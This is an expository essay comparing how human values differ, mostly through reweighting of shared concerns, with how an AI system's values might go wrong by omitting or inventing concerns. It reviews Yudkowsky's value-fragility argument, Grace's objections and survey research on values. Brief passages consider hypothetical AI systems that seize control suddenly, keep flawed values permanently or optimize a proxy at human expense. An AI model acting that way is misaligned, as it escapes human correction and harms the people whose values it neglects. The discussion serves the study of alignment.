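# Reweighted, Omitted and Invented Concerns: How Human Value Differences Compare with AI Value Errors

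## Reweighted, omitted and invented concerns

Values are the things people care about and use to judge actions and outcomes, such as fairness, safety, pleasure and the welfare of others. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have long studied how values differ across people and cultures. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people want, also ask how an AI system's values would differ from human ones if training went wrong.

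On one view, people mostly care about the same things and disagree about how much each one matters, whereas an AI system might not care about one of those things at all, or might pursue something that no human cares about. If this view is correct, giving great power to a stranger with odd priorities is much less risky than giving it to an AI system whose values are nearly right.

### Values as a weighted sum

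The simplest way to state the contrast precisely treats a person's values as a sum. Take an outcome x, score it on each thing the person cares about, multiply each score by the importance the person gives that thing, and add the results:

V(x) = w1·v1(x) + w2·v2(x) + … + wn·vn(x)

Each v is the outcome's score on one concern, meaning something the person values for its own sake. Each w is a weight that sets how much that concern counts against the others when they conflict. Only the ratios between weights affect choices, because doubling every weight doubles every total and leaves the order of outcomes unchanged. Each concern, or group of concerns, is one dimension of a value space, and the weights are the coordinates that place every person, culture or AI system at a point in it.

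Suppose two sisters must decide where their ageing father should live, and both care about his safety and his independence. A care home scores 0.9 on safety and 0.3 on independence. His own flat scores 0.5 and 0.9. The elder sister gives safety a weight of 0.7 and independence 0.3, so for her the home totals 0.72 and the flat 0.62. The younger sister reverses the weights, so for her the home totals 0.48 and the flat 0.78. This is reweighting, because both sisters hold the same concerns but give them different positive weights, and each can see what the other is worried about.

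A cousin who sees no point in independence for an old man omits that concern, giving it a weight of zero. He prefers the home, as the elder sister does, so this choice does not distinguish them. Suppose a second home is slightly safer, 0.91 instead of 0.90, but keeps residents locked in their rooms, so that independence drops from 0.3 to 0. By the elder sister's weights, the second home gains 0.007 for safety and loses 0.09 for independence, so she refuses it. The cousin accepts it, and would do so for any gain in safety, however small.

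Finally, the manager of the home has worked with inspection forms for so long that she now values a complete file for its own sake, even if nobody will ever read it. Neither sister gives complete files any weight, so relative to them the manager has an invented concern, and describing her values requires an extra term in the formula.

When one party has a concern that another lacks, whether the concern counts as omitted or invented depends on whose values are the reference point. The manager could fairly complain that the sisters omit files. In comparisons between people and AI systems, the reference point is human values. A single system can also both omit and invent concerns, for example by dropping independence and adding paperwork.

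Some differences are hard to classify under these definitions. A weight of 0.0001 is still positive, so it counts as reweighting, though in nearly every choice it will have the same effect as zero. A weight can also be negative, as when somebody values a rival's pain, attending to the same thing as a kind person but wanting the opposite. At least one well-known questionnaire allows for something like this. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) had respondents rate each value from 7, "of supreme importance", down through 0 to −1, "opposed to my values", because one culture may reject a goal that another finds desirable. A −1 falls well short of spite, though, since a monk can mark wealth as opposed to his values without wishing poverty on anyone.

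### Ends and means

The sum covers only what a person values for its own sake. Money, hammers and vaccination campaigns matter to most people because of what they lead to, so they enter the formula through their effects on the concerns. A rough test is whether someone would still want the thing if it led to nothing else.

Without this distinction, it is easy to mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in values. Two voters with identical formulas may give the same weight to reducing burglaries but disagree about whether longer prison sentences achieve that. A real difference in values can also go unnoticed, because two agents can behave alike for a long time even when one values as an end what the other values only as a means.

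### Minds that lack one thing

The AI side of the contrast draws heavily on the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He based this argument on three imagined minds, each with almost all of human value but missing one part.

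One of them lacks boredom, so it finds a single superb experience and replays it forever. Another enjoys the feelings that people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The last makes genuine discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them; Yudkowsky said he did not know whether such a mind is possible. All three are examples of omission, and Yudkowsky concluded that human value has more than one dimension "where if just that one thing is lost, the Future becomes null", though he allowed that not every loss would be so total.

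The essay's example of an invented concern is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that always takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. Its only concern is one that no human holds, so it also omits every human concern.

Yudkowsky's verdict that an eternity of one repeated experience is worth almost nothing is hard to reconcile with a weighted sum of values. An outcome without novelty can still score fully on pleasure, love and beauty, so the sum would lose only one term. For the total to fall to almost nothing, the concerns would have to combine more like factors in a product, where a single zero makes the result zero. Anyone who agrees with the verdict therefore has some reason to doubt that human values are a weighted sum, though the sum may still be useful for sorting kinds of difference.

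Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that an intelligent agent can explore to find better methods without valuing novelty for its own sake. This is a reply to the objection to the first example that every such agent needs something like boredom. A paperclip maximizer would explore a great deal at first, then less and less as the returns diminished, and would keep using the best method it had found. Humans may have acquired their taste for novelty because exploring helped their ancestors, but they now want novelty for itself, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. One reader doubted that this describes people in general, commenting that plenty of them are happy to win in the same way year after year and want new things mainly as signs of status. If so, some humans value novelty only as a means, like the AI in this stock example of an omitted value.

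The essay also describes a case that none of the three labels fits well. In it, aliens get bored, but a slightly different shade of pixel is enough to make a video game new to them. They hold something close to the human concern about boredom and may weigh it heavily, but their function v, the rule that decides which outcomes score well, is different. Their civilization would seem endlessly repetitive to humans. This could be classed as a missing human concern plus an invented alien one, or as a small distortion of a concern that both species share.

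### Why people might share their concerns

Yudkowsky relied on genetics for the human side. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) explains that an eye or an emotion needs many genes working together. Natural selection does little to favour a gene that helps only in the presence of another gene until that other gene is common. Suppose a mechanism needs six genes, each carried independently by one person in ten. Only one person in a million would have all six, so the working mechanism would appear too rarely for selection to favour its parts. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species therefore ends up in nearly everyone, and individuals vary in small ways around it. One bird has smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions: a single mutation can disable a whole mechanism, and the sexes can differ where selection pushes them in opposite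 directions.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had already made this argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They accepted that every person has a unique combination of genes, and treated both this uniqueness and our common human nature as products of evolution.

Applied to values, the genetic argument is roughly that if sympathy or the love of novelty rests on complex brain machinery, nearly everyone has that machinery, and the small genetic differences between people make it stronger or weaker. People therefore tend to share the same concerns but weight them differently. An AI system does not have this shared ancestry. It may pick up human concerns from human writing or feedback, but the genetic argument gives no assurance that it will.

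This argument is more convincing for wings than for values. When a reader asked whether the principle also covers ideas, Yudkowsky said no, because people can change many parts of an idea or an artifact at once. Culture may supply much of the content of a concern for ritual purity or for the wishes of dead ancestors, and the genetic argument does not apply to that content.

Some genetic variants are advantageous only while they are rare, so selection maintains several types at once, and another reader suggested that human personalities include many such types. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) reported Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's view that humans have probably had too little time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment, but that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects. If so, these minor adaptations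 seem more likely to widen differences in how much weight people give to shared concerns than to give some people concerns that others lack.

Knockouts are perhaps more troubling for the idea of shared concerns. About 2% of people may be unable to recognize faces, according to a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, and the condition long went unnoticed because those who have it work around it and do not discuss it. Someone who lacked a common concern could hide the lack in the same way, or never discover it.

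### Rokeach's assumption

Psychologists reached a similar picture of human differences without appealing to genes. The American psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose 1973 book *The Nature of Human Values* shaped much later survey work, assumed that people everywhere hold the same values to different degrees. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, gives the example of two people who both believe that honesty is important, but one gives it more weight in decisions. Rokeach listed 36 values, divided into 18 "terminal" values, or desirable end states such as self-respect, and 18 "instrumental" values, or ways of behaving such as politeness and courage. These labels do not exactly match the distinction between ends and means, since a person can value courage for its own sake.

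Rokeach did not claim to have found that the values were universal. Schwartz quotes the warning in the same book that "no claim can yet be made" that the list is comprehensive and applies everywhere. The method could not have established this. Respondents ranked the values, so one had to come last whether the respondent cared about it a little or not at all. Rokeach had also drawn the list from the research literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, so a concern absent from all of these could not appear on it. A survey of this kind measures reweighting well but can barely detect omission or invention. Later surveys, including those that *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compares with a baseline common to many cultures, are better suited to testing the assumption of universality.

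### A face without nostrils

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, objected in 2019 to the examples on the AI side. In each, Grace observed, somebody writes down a description of human value and leaves out an entire item, much as a person describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils. But nobody builds face generators that way any more. They learn from a great many pictures and make imperfect faces, most of which still look very much like faces. Grace guessed that values learned from examples would also be somewhat off, and that such errors would destroy much less than forgetting to say that consciousness is good. In the weighted sum, every w and v would be slightly wrong, but none of the human terms would be missing.

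Grace also questioned the fragility argument's assumption that an AI system seizes control suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct errors faster than that influence grows. Corporations and political processes already pull away from broad human values, and law and social pressure pull them back. Grace found the existing situation alarming, but saw no obvious reason to think that imperfectly aligned AI would be worse, and considered this an empirical question about the sizes of the effects. Her later *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the broader argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence.

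Critics of the face analogy replied that a generator produces typical faces, whereas a powerful AI system would search for whatever scores highest by its own standard. The image that a face detector rates most face-like may not look human. Defenders answered that the analogy made only the narrower point that learned models of complicated things tend not to leave out a key feature. Both sides can be right, because a model may include every feature of a face and still give its top score to something grotesque. Evidence about what a system has learned is therefore not enough to predict what happens when the system optimizes for it.

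In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith acknowledges Grace's point and asks whether the fragility argument, if it works at all, would also count against many humans.

### Four claims

The contrast between human differences and AI errors combines four claims, which can fail separately:

1. Humans share their concerns and differ mainly in weights. A culture that gives no weight to something others value for its own sake would count against this, and so would a concern that only one culture holds.
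2. AI value errors omit or invent concerns. Grace's alternative is that they are small and spread over everything the system has learned.
3. The kind of error decides how bad the result is. This fails if an extreme reweighting can do as much damage as an omission, or if some omissions are cheap.
4. Values have dimensions at all, so that "the same concern with a different weight" picks out something definite.

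Researchers disagree about what the dimensions would be. Rokeach thought the 36 values were unlikely to reduce to fewer factors, while Schwartz sorted nearly every item on earlier lists into ten types. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark for the values of AI agents, collects 28 value systems from the literature, with 332 dimensions in total. Many of these overlap. The inventory has separate entries for a preference for order and a preference for predictability. It also lists both indulgence and restraint, although it defines restraint as controlling the gratification that indulgence permits.

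How an error is classified can depend on how finely the list divides concerns. Schwartz's ten types of value include stimulation, which covers excitement, novelty and challenge. If Yudkowsky's mind without boredom still valued excitement and challenge, it would lack a concern on any list that counts novelty separately, but it would still have all ten of Schwartz's types.

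## Questionnaires and factor analysis: do people share the same values?

Rokeach listed 36 values but did not establish whether they were all distinct. If the people who prize politeness are nearly always the people who prize obedience, the two values may reflect a single concern. Psychologists shorten such lists with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups survey items whose answers rise and fall together across people. Much of the evidence about shared human values comes from factor analysis and related methods, so it depends heavily on what these methods can detect.

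### An invented survey

Suppose a town council asks 1,000 residents how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, with these statements:

1. It upsets me to see someone cry.
2. People should give to those who have less.
3. Hurting animals is a serious wrong.
4. Children should obey their parents.
5. Old customs are worth keeping.
6. A society needs leaders whom people respect.
7. A happy life would be worth less if everything in it were an illusion.

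The analyst first computes the correlation between each pair of statements. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when residents who give one statement a higher mark than average tend to do the same for the other, and zero when they tend to mark the other neither higher nor lower than average. Suppose statements 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72, 1 and 3 at 0.63, and 2 and 3 at 0.56. Statements 4 and 5 correlate at 0.56, 4 and 6 at 0.48, and 5 and 6 at 0.42, but none of these three correlates with any of the first three.

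The analyst then supposes that one hidden quantity, or factor, lies behind the answers in each group, and writes every answer as

answer = τ + λ × f + e

Here f is how much of the hidden quantity a resident has compared with the average resident. The loading λ is how strongly answers to the statement depend on f. The intercept τ is the expected answer for a resident with an average f, and e is everything else that affected this resident's answer, such as misreading the statement or a recent quarrel with a parent.

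The analyst can calculate the loadings from the correlations. To do this, the analyst rescales f and the answers so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and assumes that the e terms are unrelated to f and to one another. The correlation between two statements in a group then equals the product of their loadings, so λ1 × λ2 = 0.72, λ1 × λ3 = 0.63 and λ2 × λ3 = 0.56. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives λ1² = 0.81, so the first loading is 0.9, and the other two are 0.8 and 0.7. The same steps give 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for statements 4 to 6.

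Real correlations never fit this neatly, so software searches for the loadings that come closest to reproducing all of them, and the analyst decides how many factors to keep. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher uses the data to work out which items belong to which factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies this in advance and checks how well the model fits the data. Either way, a person has to name the factors, and more than one name can fit. The factor behind statements 1 to 3 could be called "compassion" or "wanting to look kind in front of the council".

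### The statement everyone agrees with

If all 1,000 residents give statement 7 the top mark, nobody deviates from the average. A correlation compares such deviations, so calculating one here would mean dividing by zero, and the analyst has to leave the statement out. In the formula, if everybody has the same amount of a concern, λ × f is the same for everybody and can't be separated from the intercept.

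Factors therefore capture how people differ, and a concern that everyone holds equally produces no factor, which seriously limits the use of factors as a list of what humans care about. One of Yudkowsky's imagined minds enjoyed its discoveries and friendships without caring whether they were real, so it lacked roughly the concern that statement 7 expresses. If nearly all humans share that concern, even a flawless factor analysis of human values would omit it, and an AI system could match people on every factor while lacking a concern whose loss he thought could ruin the future.

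Boredom is a different case, because people plainly vary in how much novelty they want, and a well-designed survey can pick that up.

The method can also merge concerns. If the residents who care most about strangers were always the ones who care most about animals, the two concerns would yield one factor, although an AI system might have either without the other. A low factor score does not mean that a concern is absent, either. Because f measures each resident against the rest, the lowest scorer on compassion in an unusually kind town could still be very kind.

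The raw answers do contain evidence of the shared concern, since the average for statement 7 is 7. Researchers who want to know what people have in common need to look at averages as well as factors.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz began by reasoning that people everywhere have to meet their biological needs, coordinate with others and keep their groups alive. He derived ten values from these requirements rather than from correlations. The table gives definitions adapted from Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, and each value's average rank in the 13 national samples of Schwartz and Bardi.

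| Value | What it covers | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 2–3 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 8 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 7 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 6 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 10 |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | 4 |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | 5 |
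| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | 9 |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | 1 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 2–3 |

The values form a circle in roughly this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, explain the arrangement by the consequences of acting on each value. Pursuing success tends to interfere with helping people who need one's time, so achievement and benevolence lie far apart. Success and authority often come together, so achievement and power are neighbours. Two axes summarize the circle. One contrasts self-interest with concern for others, and the other contrasts openness to change with preserving the existing order.

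If the theory is right, the weights in people's value formulas are correlated. Someone who gives power an unusually high weight, for example, will probably give universalism a low one. Two numbers may then describe much of how people's priorities differ, though this does not mean that people have only two concerns.

There is nothing special about the number ten either. Schwartz compared the circle to the continuum of colours, which people can divide into as many named bands as they find useful. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the circle into 19 values, splitting self-direction, for example, into autonomy of thought and autonomy of action. A new questionnaire given to 6,059 people in 10 countries supported the distinction between all 19.

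Schwartz and his collaborators used factor analysis alongside multidimensional scaling, which draws a map where items with similar patterns of answers lie close together. The map's general layout recurs in dozens of countries, but its proportions vary. A meta-analysis, *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, found that values focused on society oppose values focused on oneself in most countries, while the opposition between growth and self-protection was pronounced only in the richer ones.

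It is harder to test whether the ten values leave anything out. Schwartz and Bardi report that researchers in 18 countries each added up to six values that seemed locally important but were missing from the survey. The added values correlated with the existing types they were expected to fit, and the analysis revealed no new kind of motivation. This is good evidence against a large missing dimension on which people in those countries differ, but much weaker evidence against a missing concern on which they agree, for the same reason that statement 7 produced no factor. None of the ten definitions mentions whether experiences are real, or whether anyone is conscious to have them.

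### One ranking in 63 nations

Comparing average ratings can show agreement that factor analysis cannot. Schwartz and Bardi gathered three sets of data: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations, and about 19,000 students from 54 nations. Together these covered 63 nations. For each national sample, they calculated the average importance of each of the ten values, then correlated these ten averages with those of the other samples in the same set.

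The correlations were very high, averaging 0.92 for the 13 representative samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students, and 83% of all samples reached at least 0.80. Benevolence came first and power last in all three sets. So people in different countries seem to share a list of values and, on average, to rank them in a similar order.

The main exceptions were in Africa, where the mean correlation was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Respondents in all the black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. The African samples correlated closely with one another, at 0.92 and 0.94, which suggests that they shared a different order of values and that the difference was not just noise. There was still some noise in the data. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and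 Uganda, the answers did not clearly separate several of the ten values, and Schwartz and Bardi suspected that many people find it unnatural to rate abstract words with numbers.

Two groups can disagree about values even when their averages are highly correlated. The teachers' and students' averages correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Teachers cared more about security and tradition, and students cared more about pleasure and stimulation.

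Schwartz and Bardi offered a tentative explanation for the common order. Every society has to secure cooperation within families and other close groups, so it teaches benevolence early and often. It also needs people who work and solve problems, and it has to let them satisfy some of their own desires. Unlike Yudkowsky's genetic explanation, this one rests partly on what societies need to function, and it tries to explain how much weight people give their concerns as well as which concerns they have.

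The 83% is a share of samples, not of people, so it doesn't show whether some individuals omit a value entirely. If 95% of a sample rate benevolence at 6 and the other 5% rate it at 0, the average is 5.7. A sample in which everyone cares nearly as much as that 95% would have the same average. A small minority with no concern for others would therefore leave the ranking unchanged.

Another problem is that researchers adjust scores before comparing them, because some people give high ratings to everything and others rarely do. Schwartz and Bardi shifted each sample's scores so that their overall average was 4.00, and other researchers often centre each person's scores in the same way. Suppose Ana rates three values at 7, 6 and 5, while Ben rates them at 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting each person's average gives both of them scores of +1, 0 and −1, even though Ana considers her lowest-rated value important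 and Ben rated his "not important".

Centring is reasonable if Ben just rarely gives high ratings, but misleading if he really does not care. In the weighted sum, only the ratios between weights affect choices, and subtraction does not preserve them. It also removes the zero point, which separates omission from reweighting. Counting the people who chose 0 or −1 before any adjustment would be a more direct check, although some of them would surely have misread the scale.

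### Moral foundations

Schwartz's surveys cover everything people might want from life. Other researchers study only what people consider right and wrong. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004, holds that cultures build their moralities on a small set of intuitions available to everyone: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (2011) has 30 items. Respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations are to their moral judgments and how much they agree with 15 moral claims. American liberals tend to score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives tend to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. This is a standard example of reweighting within one country.

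Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed 464,229 people's answers and found that the model fitted much better once it allowed for the difference between the two question formats. Some of what looked like moral structure came from people giving similar answers to similarly worded questions.

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD refers to the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies that supply most psychological data.) They dropped the relevance format and split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit). They cut 116 candidate items in stages to 36, six for each foundation. The early stages included 3,360 people in five populations, the main study included 3,902 people in 19 further countries, and a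 final check included 1,410 people in three populations.

The results support splitting fairness, which the first questionnaire treated as one dimension, into equality and proportionality. Across the 19 countries, scores on the two had an average correlation of only 0.21. The correlation varied by country, from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In Belgium, how much people cared about equal shares was almost unrelated to how much they cared about merit.

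The items fit the six named factors unevenly. All the care items load between 0.64 and 0.74 on their factor, but one loyalty item, about the strength of a sports team, loads at just 0.10 on loyalty. For purity, two items about chastity and virginity load at 0.84 and 0.79, while the statement that people should treat the body as a temple loads at only 0.21, and more heavily on authority. The purity factor therefore seems to mostly reflect attitudes to sex. Fieldwork is a better way than factor loadings to investigate whether purity is a separate concern at all.

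### When group averages can be compared

Suppose people in a second country take the town council's survey and score higher on statements 4 to 6. They may care more about authority. Or perhaps schoolchildren there learn the phrase "children should obey their parents" by heart, so everyone marks that statement 0.9 points higher than their concern for authority would lead them to. This would raise the average of the three statements by 0.3 points even if the two countries' values were the same.

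Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Davidov and colleagues describe three levels, each stricter than the last, which correspond to parts of the formula above.

- Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings λ are also equal. Researchers can then compare how a value relates to other things, such as whether tradition goes with religious attendance in both countries.
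- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts τ are equal too. Only then does a difference in average answers have to come from a difference in average f.

The stock phrase raises an intercept, so it violates only the third condition. Researchers who checked only the first two would find no problem and could report a false difference in values.

Davidov and colleagues applied these tests to answers from 39,596 people in 20 countries who had completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire for the European Social Survey. When they analysed each country separately, they found between five and eight distinct values rather than ten. In the joint analysis, they had to merge three pairs of values, including universalism with benevolence. This does not count heavily against the theory, because nearly all the merged pairs were neighbours on the circle and the questionnaire had only two items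 for most values.

With seven values and a few adjustments, the model met the configural and metric conditions but failed the scalar one. A common index of fit, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.91 to 0.82 when the researchers required equal intercepts. They concluded that these data should not be used to compare average values across all 20 countries at once. After letting a few intercepts differ, they could compare some pairs of countries. For instance, Spaniards rated the importance of security 0.91 points higher than Danes did on a six-point scale.

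Later tests were more lenient. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2018), in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, allowed small differences between countries in data from 274,447 respondents in 15 countries. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost every round of the survey, but conservation and self-transcendence (which includes benevolence and universalism) passed only in some of the countries.

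The questionnaire for the 19 narrower values did better. *The Cross-National Invariance Properties of a New Scale* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) tested it in eight countries, and 10 of the 19 values met the exact scalar condition. When researchers reanalysed the same data with the approximate method, all 19 passed.

The first moral foundations questionnaire had a more basic problem. One research team gave its 20-item short form to students in 27 countries and first tried the five-factor model in nine of them. In all nine, the model implied a correlation above 1 between at least two factors, which is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than the data can support. A revised model ran in six of the next nine countries but in only two of the last nine. In contrast, *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* reports support for all five foundations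 in data from 30 societies, though the loadings differed between WEIRD societies and the rest.

For the revised questionnaire, Atari and colleagues used an approximate method in which a scale passes if no more than a quarter of its intercepts differ across countries. Each foundation has 114 intercepts, one for each of six items in each of 19 countries. About 5% of them differed for care and 39.5% for purity, so the researchers advised caution in comparing average purity scores. Loyalty passed with 24.6%, but would have failed if one more intercept had differed.

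### Is non-invariance a real problem?

Some researchers think these tests discard good data. The political scientist Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who long directed the World Values Survey, built an index of "emancipative values", roughly support for personal freedom and equal opportunity. When a methodologist criticized their position on invariance, Welzel replied in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016) that demanding internal coherence leads scholars to reject measures that relate strongly to what they should relate to.

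Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, added a mathematical argument. Answer scales have a top and a bottom, so when a country's average lies near either end, answers have little room to vary. For example, if half the people in a country say yes to each of two yes/no questions, the correlation between the questions can be as high as 1. If half the people in another country say yes to one question and 98% say yes to the other, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.14. The loadings will differ, and the questionnaire will fail the metric test, even if people in both countries understand the questions in exactly the same way.

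This is a milder form of the problem with statement 7. The correlations weaken as a country approaches unanimity and disappear when it gets there. If Welzel and colleagues are right about how common this is, some apparent failures of invariance arise because people in one population agree with each other more than people in another do.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) answered that factor-analytic methods designed for ordered categories can handle averages near the end of a scale. This seems right as long as some people still give other answers, but no method can find a correlation when everyone gives the same answer. Welzel and colleagues prefer to test whether a measure relates to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues objected that comparing such relations across countries already assumes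 that the measure is comparable.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, were more conciliatory and agreed that researchers should not rely narrowly on a single statistical tool. But a measure can make valid predictions and still be systematically biased. Bathroom scales that add five kilograms in one country would still predict who has trouble climbing stairs there, but would be useless for comparing that country's average weight with another's. A rejoinder from Welzel's side, *Against the Mainstream*, offered a mathematical proof that unequal averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. That weakens the case for reading every failed test as a difference in understanding, but it does not remove any systematic bias in the averages.

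In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) examined how much correcting for non-invariance changes country scores in practice, using questions about social and political trust answered by 546,954 respondents in 39 countries between 2002 and 2024. Simple country averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with the corrected scores, although the simple averages made the estimates look more precise than they were. Trust is not a value in Schwartz's sense, and Bratt warned that the result depends on the data, so it does not show that simple averages would work as well for the value scales.

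Bratt also found that passing an invariance test does not guarantee comparability. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in alone, which probably made them less inclined to give flattering answers. A bias that raises or lowers all the items together can look exactly like a real change in trust.

*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) goes further and argues that invariance testing grew out of concerns about selecting individuals fairly, and that its assumptions seldom apply to comparisons between societies. A biased exam can keep a candidate from getting a job, but a small bias in a country's average may not change any conclusion.

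The dispute over scalar invariance has only a small bearing on whether people share the same concerns. Scalar invariance matters for claims such as "Spaniards weight security more heavily than Danes". Two populations can both have a concern even if the test for invariance fails, and some individuals may lack it even if the test succeeds. The order of values is similar in most countries, probably too consistently to be an accident of translation, but the exact differences between national weights are much less certain.

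### Items that drop out

The way researchers build a questionnaire also affects what they can find. Early in their work, Atari and colleagues considered removing items on which answers piled up at the top or bottom of the scale. This is sensible when the aim is to measure differences, because an item that everyone endorses does not help tell people apart. But it means statement 7 might never have reached the final questionnaire.

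Boehnke, in *Measurement Invariance*, points out that researchers also usually drop items that are not equivalent across cultures, and proposes a way to keep items that work in only one culture. An item about what a family owes its dead might matter enormously in one country and puzzle respondents in the other 18. Dropping it makes the questionnaire more comparable across countries, but removes evidence that could show that one culture has a concern others lack.

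The surviving items tend to be ones that people in every sample understand in much the same way but disagree about. A questionnaire made of such items will tend to show people sharing concerns and weighting them differently, even if they also have concerns that everyone agrees on or concerns found only in some groups. Lists that start from dictionary words avoid part of this selection, because their compilers do not have to think of the concerns first.

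## Values in dictionaries and ethnographic texts

Researchers who compile values from a dictionary rely on the lexical hypothesis, the idea that speakers of a language make words for what matters to them. Personality psychologists adopted this idea first. People who live together need to warn one another about liars and praise the generous, so their vocabulary should cover most of the differences in character that they notice. According to *From Affect to Values*, the more significant a characteristic is, the more likely people are to express it in language.

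If the hypothesis holds for values too, and Estonians care about something that Rokeach and Schwartz overlooked, an Estonian dictionary should contain a word for it.

### From a dictionary to a list of factors

In 2002, Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik published the first dictionary study of values, on Estonian. They identified 560 words related to values and cut the list to 78. Participants rated themselves on these words, and the researchers used principal component analysis to sort the words into six groups.

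Researchers have to shorten their word lists because few people will carefully rate hundreds of near-synonyms, but every cut limits what they can find later. *On the Curious History of the Big Six* identifies common adjectives with a strong moral meaning and traces their treatment in the main English and German personality studies up to 1993. Early investigators had excluded such words wholly or in part, which made it harder to discover an important dimension of personality.

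In *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals*, Wilkowski, Fetterman and colleagues (2019) kept a much longer list of 1,060 English words for goals and asked 1,026 people how committed they were to pursuing or avoiding each one. Boele De Raad and colleagues (2016) compared value words from the Netherlands, Austria and Spain, using 139 words common to all three countries' lists. Other researchers have since built value lists from text written by AI systems.

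The table matches these studies' word groups with Schwartz's values. The matches are rough and based mostly on the names researchers gave the groups.

| Closest of Schwartz's values | Estonian | Dutch, German and Spanish | English goal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, universalism | Benevolence, broadmindedness | Virtue | Inclusiveness |
| Tradition, conformity | Conservatism | Spirituality | Tradition |
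| Power, achievement | Self-enhancement | Pride and reputation | Prominence |
| Hedonism | Hedonism | Pleasure | none |
| Self-direction | Self-realization | Self-direction | none |
| Security | none | none | Negativity prevention |

Care for others, tradition and status recur in all three studies, and every group overlaps at least partly with Schwartz's list. But groups with similar names can differ in meaning. When Aavik and Allik compared their six groups with scores on Schwartz's survey, each group correlated with several of his values, but only moderately. The two broad axes of Schwartz's circle still appeared in the Estonian data.

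### Beauty, security and the number of words

Beauty is the best candidate for a concern that appears in only one language. In *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), a critique of De Raad's work, Schwartz could find only one dictionary study, of Dutch, with a factor even partly about aesthetics. None of the researchers Schwartz had invited to add missing values to the survey had proposed beauty. Schwartz inferred that the pursuit of beauty motivates few people. Alternatively, most people may want beautiful surroundings to a similar degree, which would also keep a factor from appearing.

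Security came fourth in Schwartz and Bardi's cross-national ranking, but De Raad and colleagues found no component for it. In a larger analysis of the same three countries, the only word that referred directly to security ranked 43rd in a group of words about competence and self-realization. Schwartz saw this as a failure of the dictionary method, since security dominates people's motives whenever they feel threatened.

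Part of the explanation may be the number of words a language has for each value. A single word cannot form a factor, so a language with a dozen words for courtesy and one for safety could produce a courtesy factor and no safety factor, even if its speakers would give up courtesy before safety.

Combining languages creates a further problem, because researchers look for what the lists share. For five of the 15 values from the three countries' separate lists, no single shared component captured even half of the variation. Schwartz expected this loss to grow as researchers added languages. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, replied to each criticism and compared how well the two approaches cover the domain. But Schwartz seems to be right on this point, because a concern that only one community holds is the most likely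 to be missing from a shared list.

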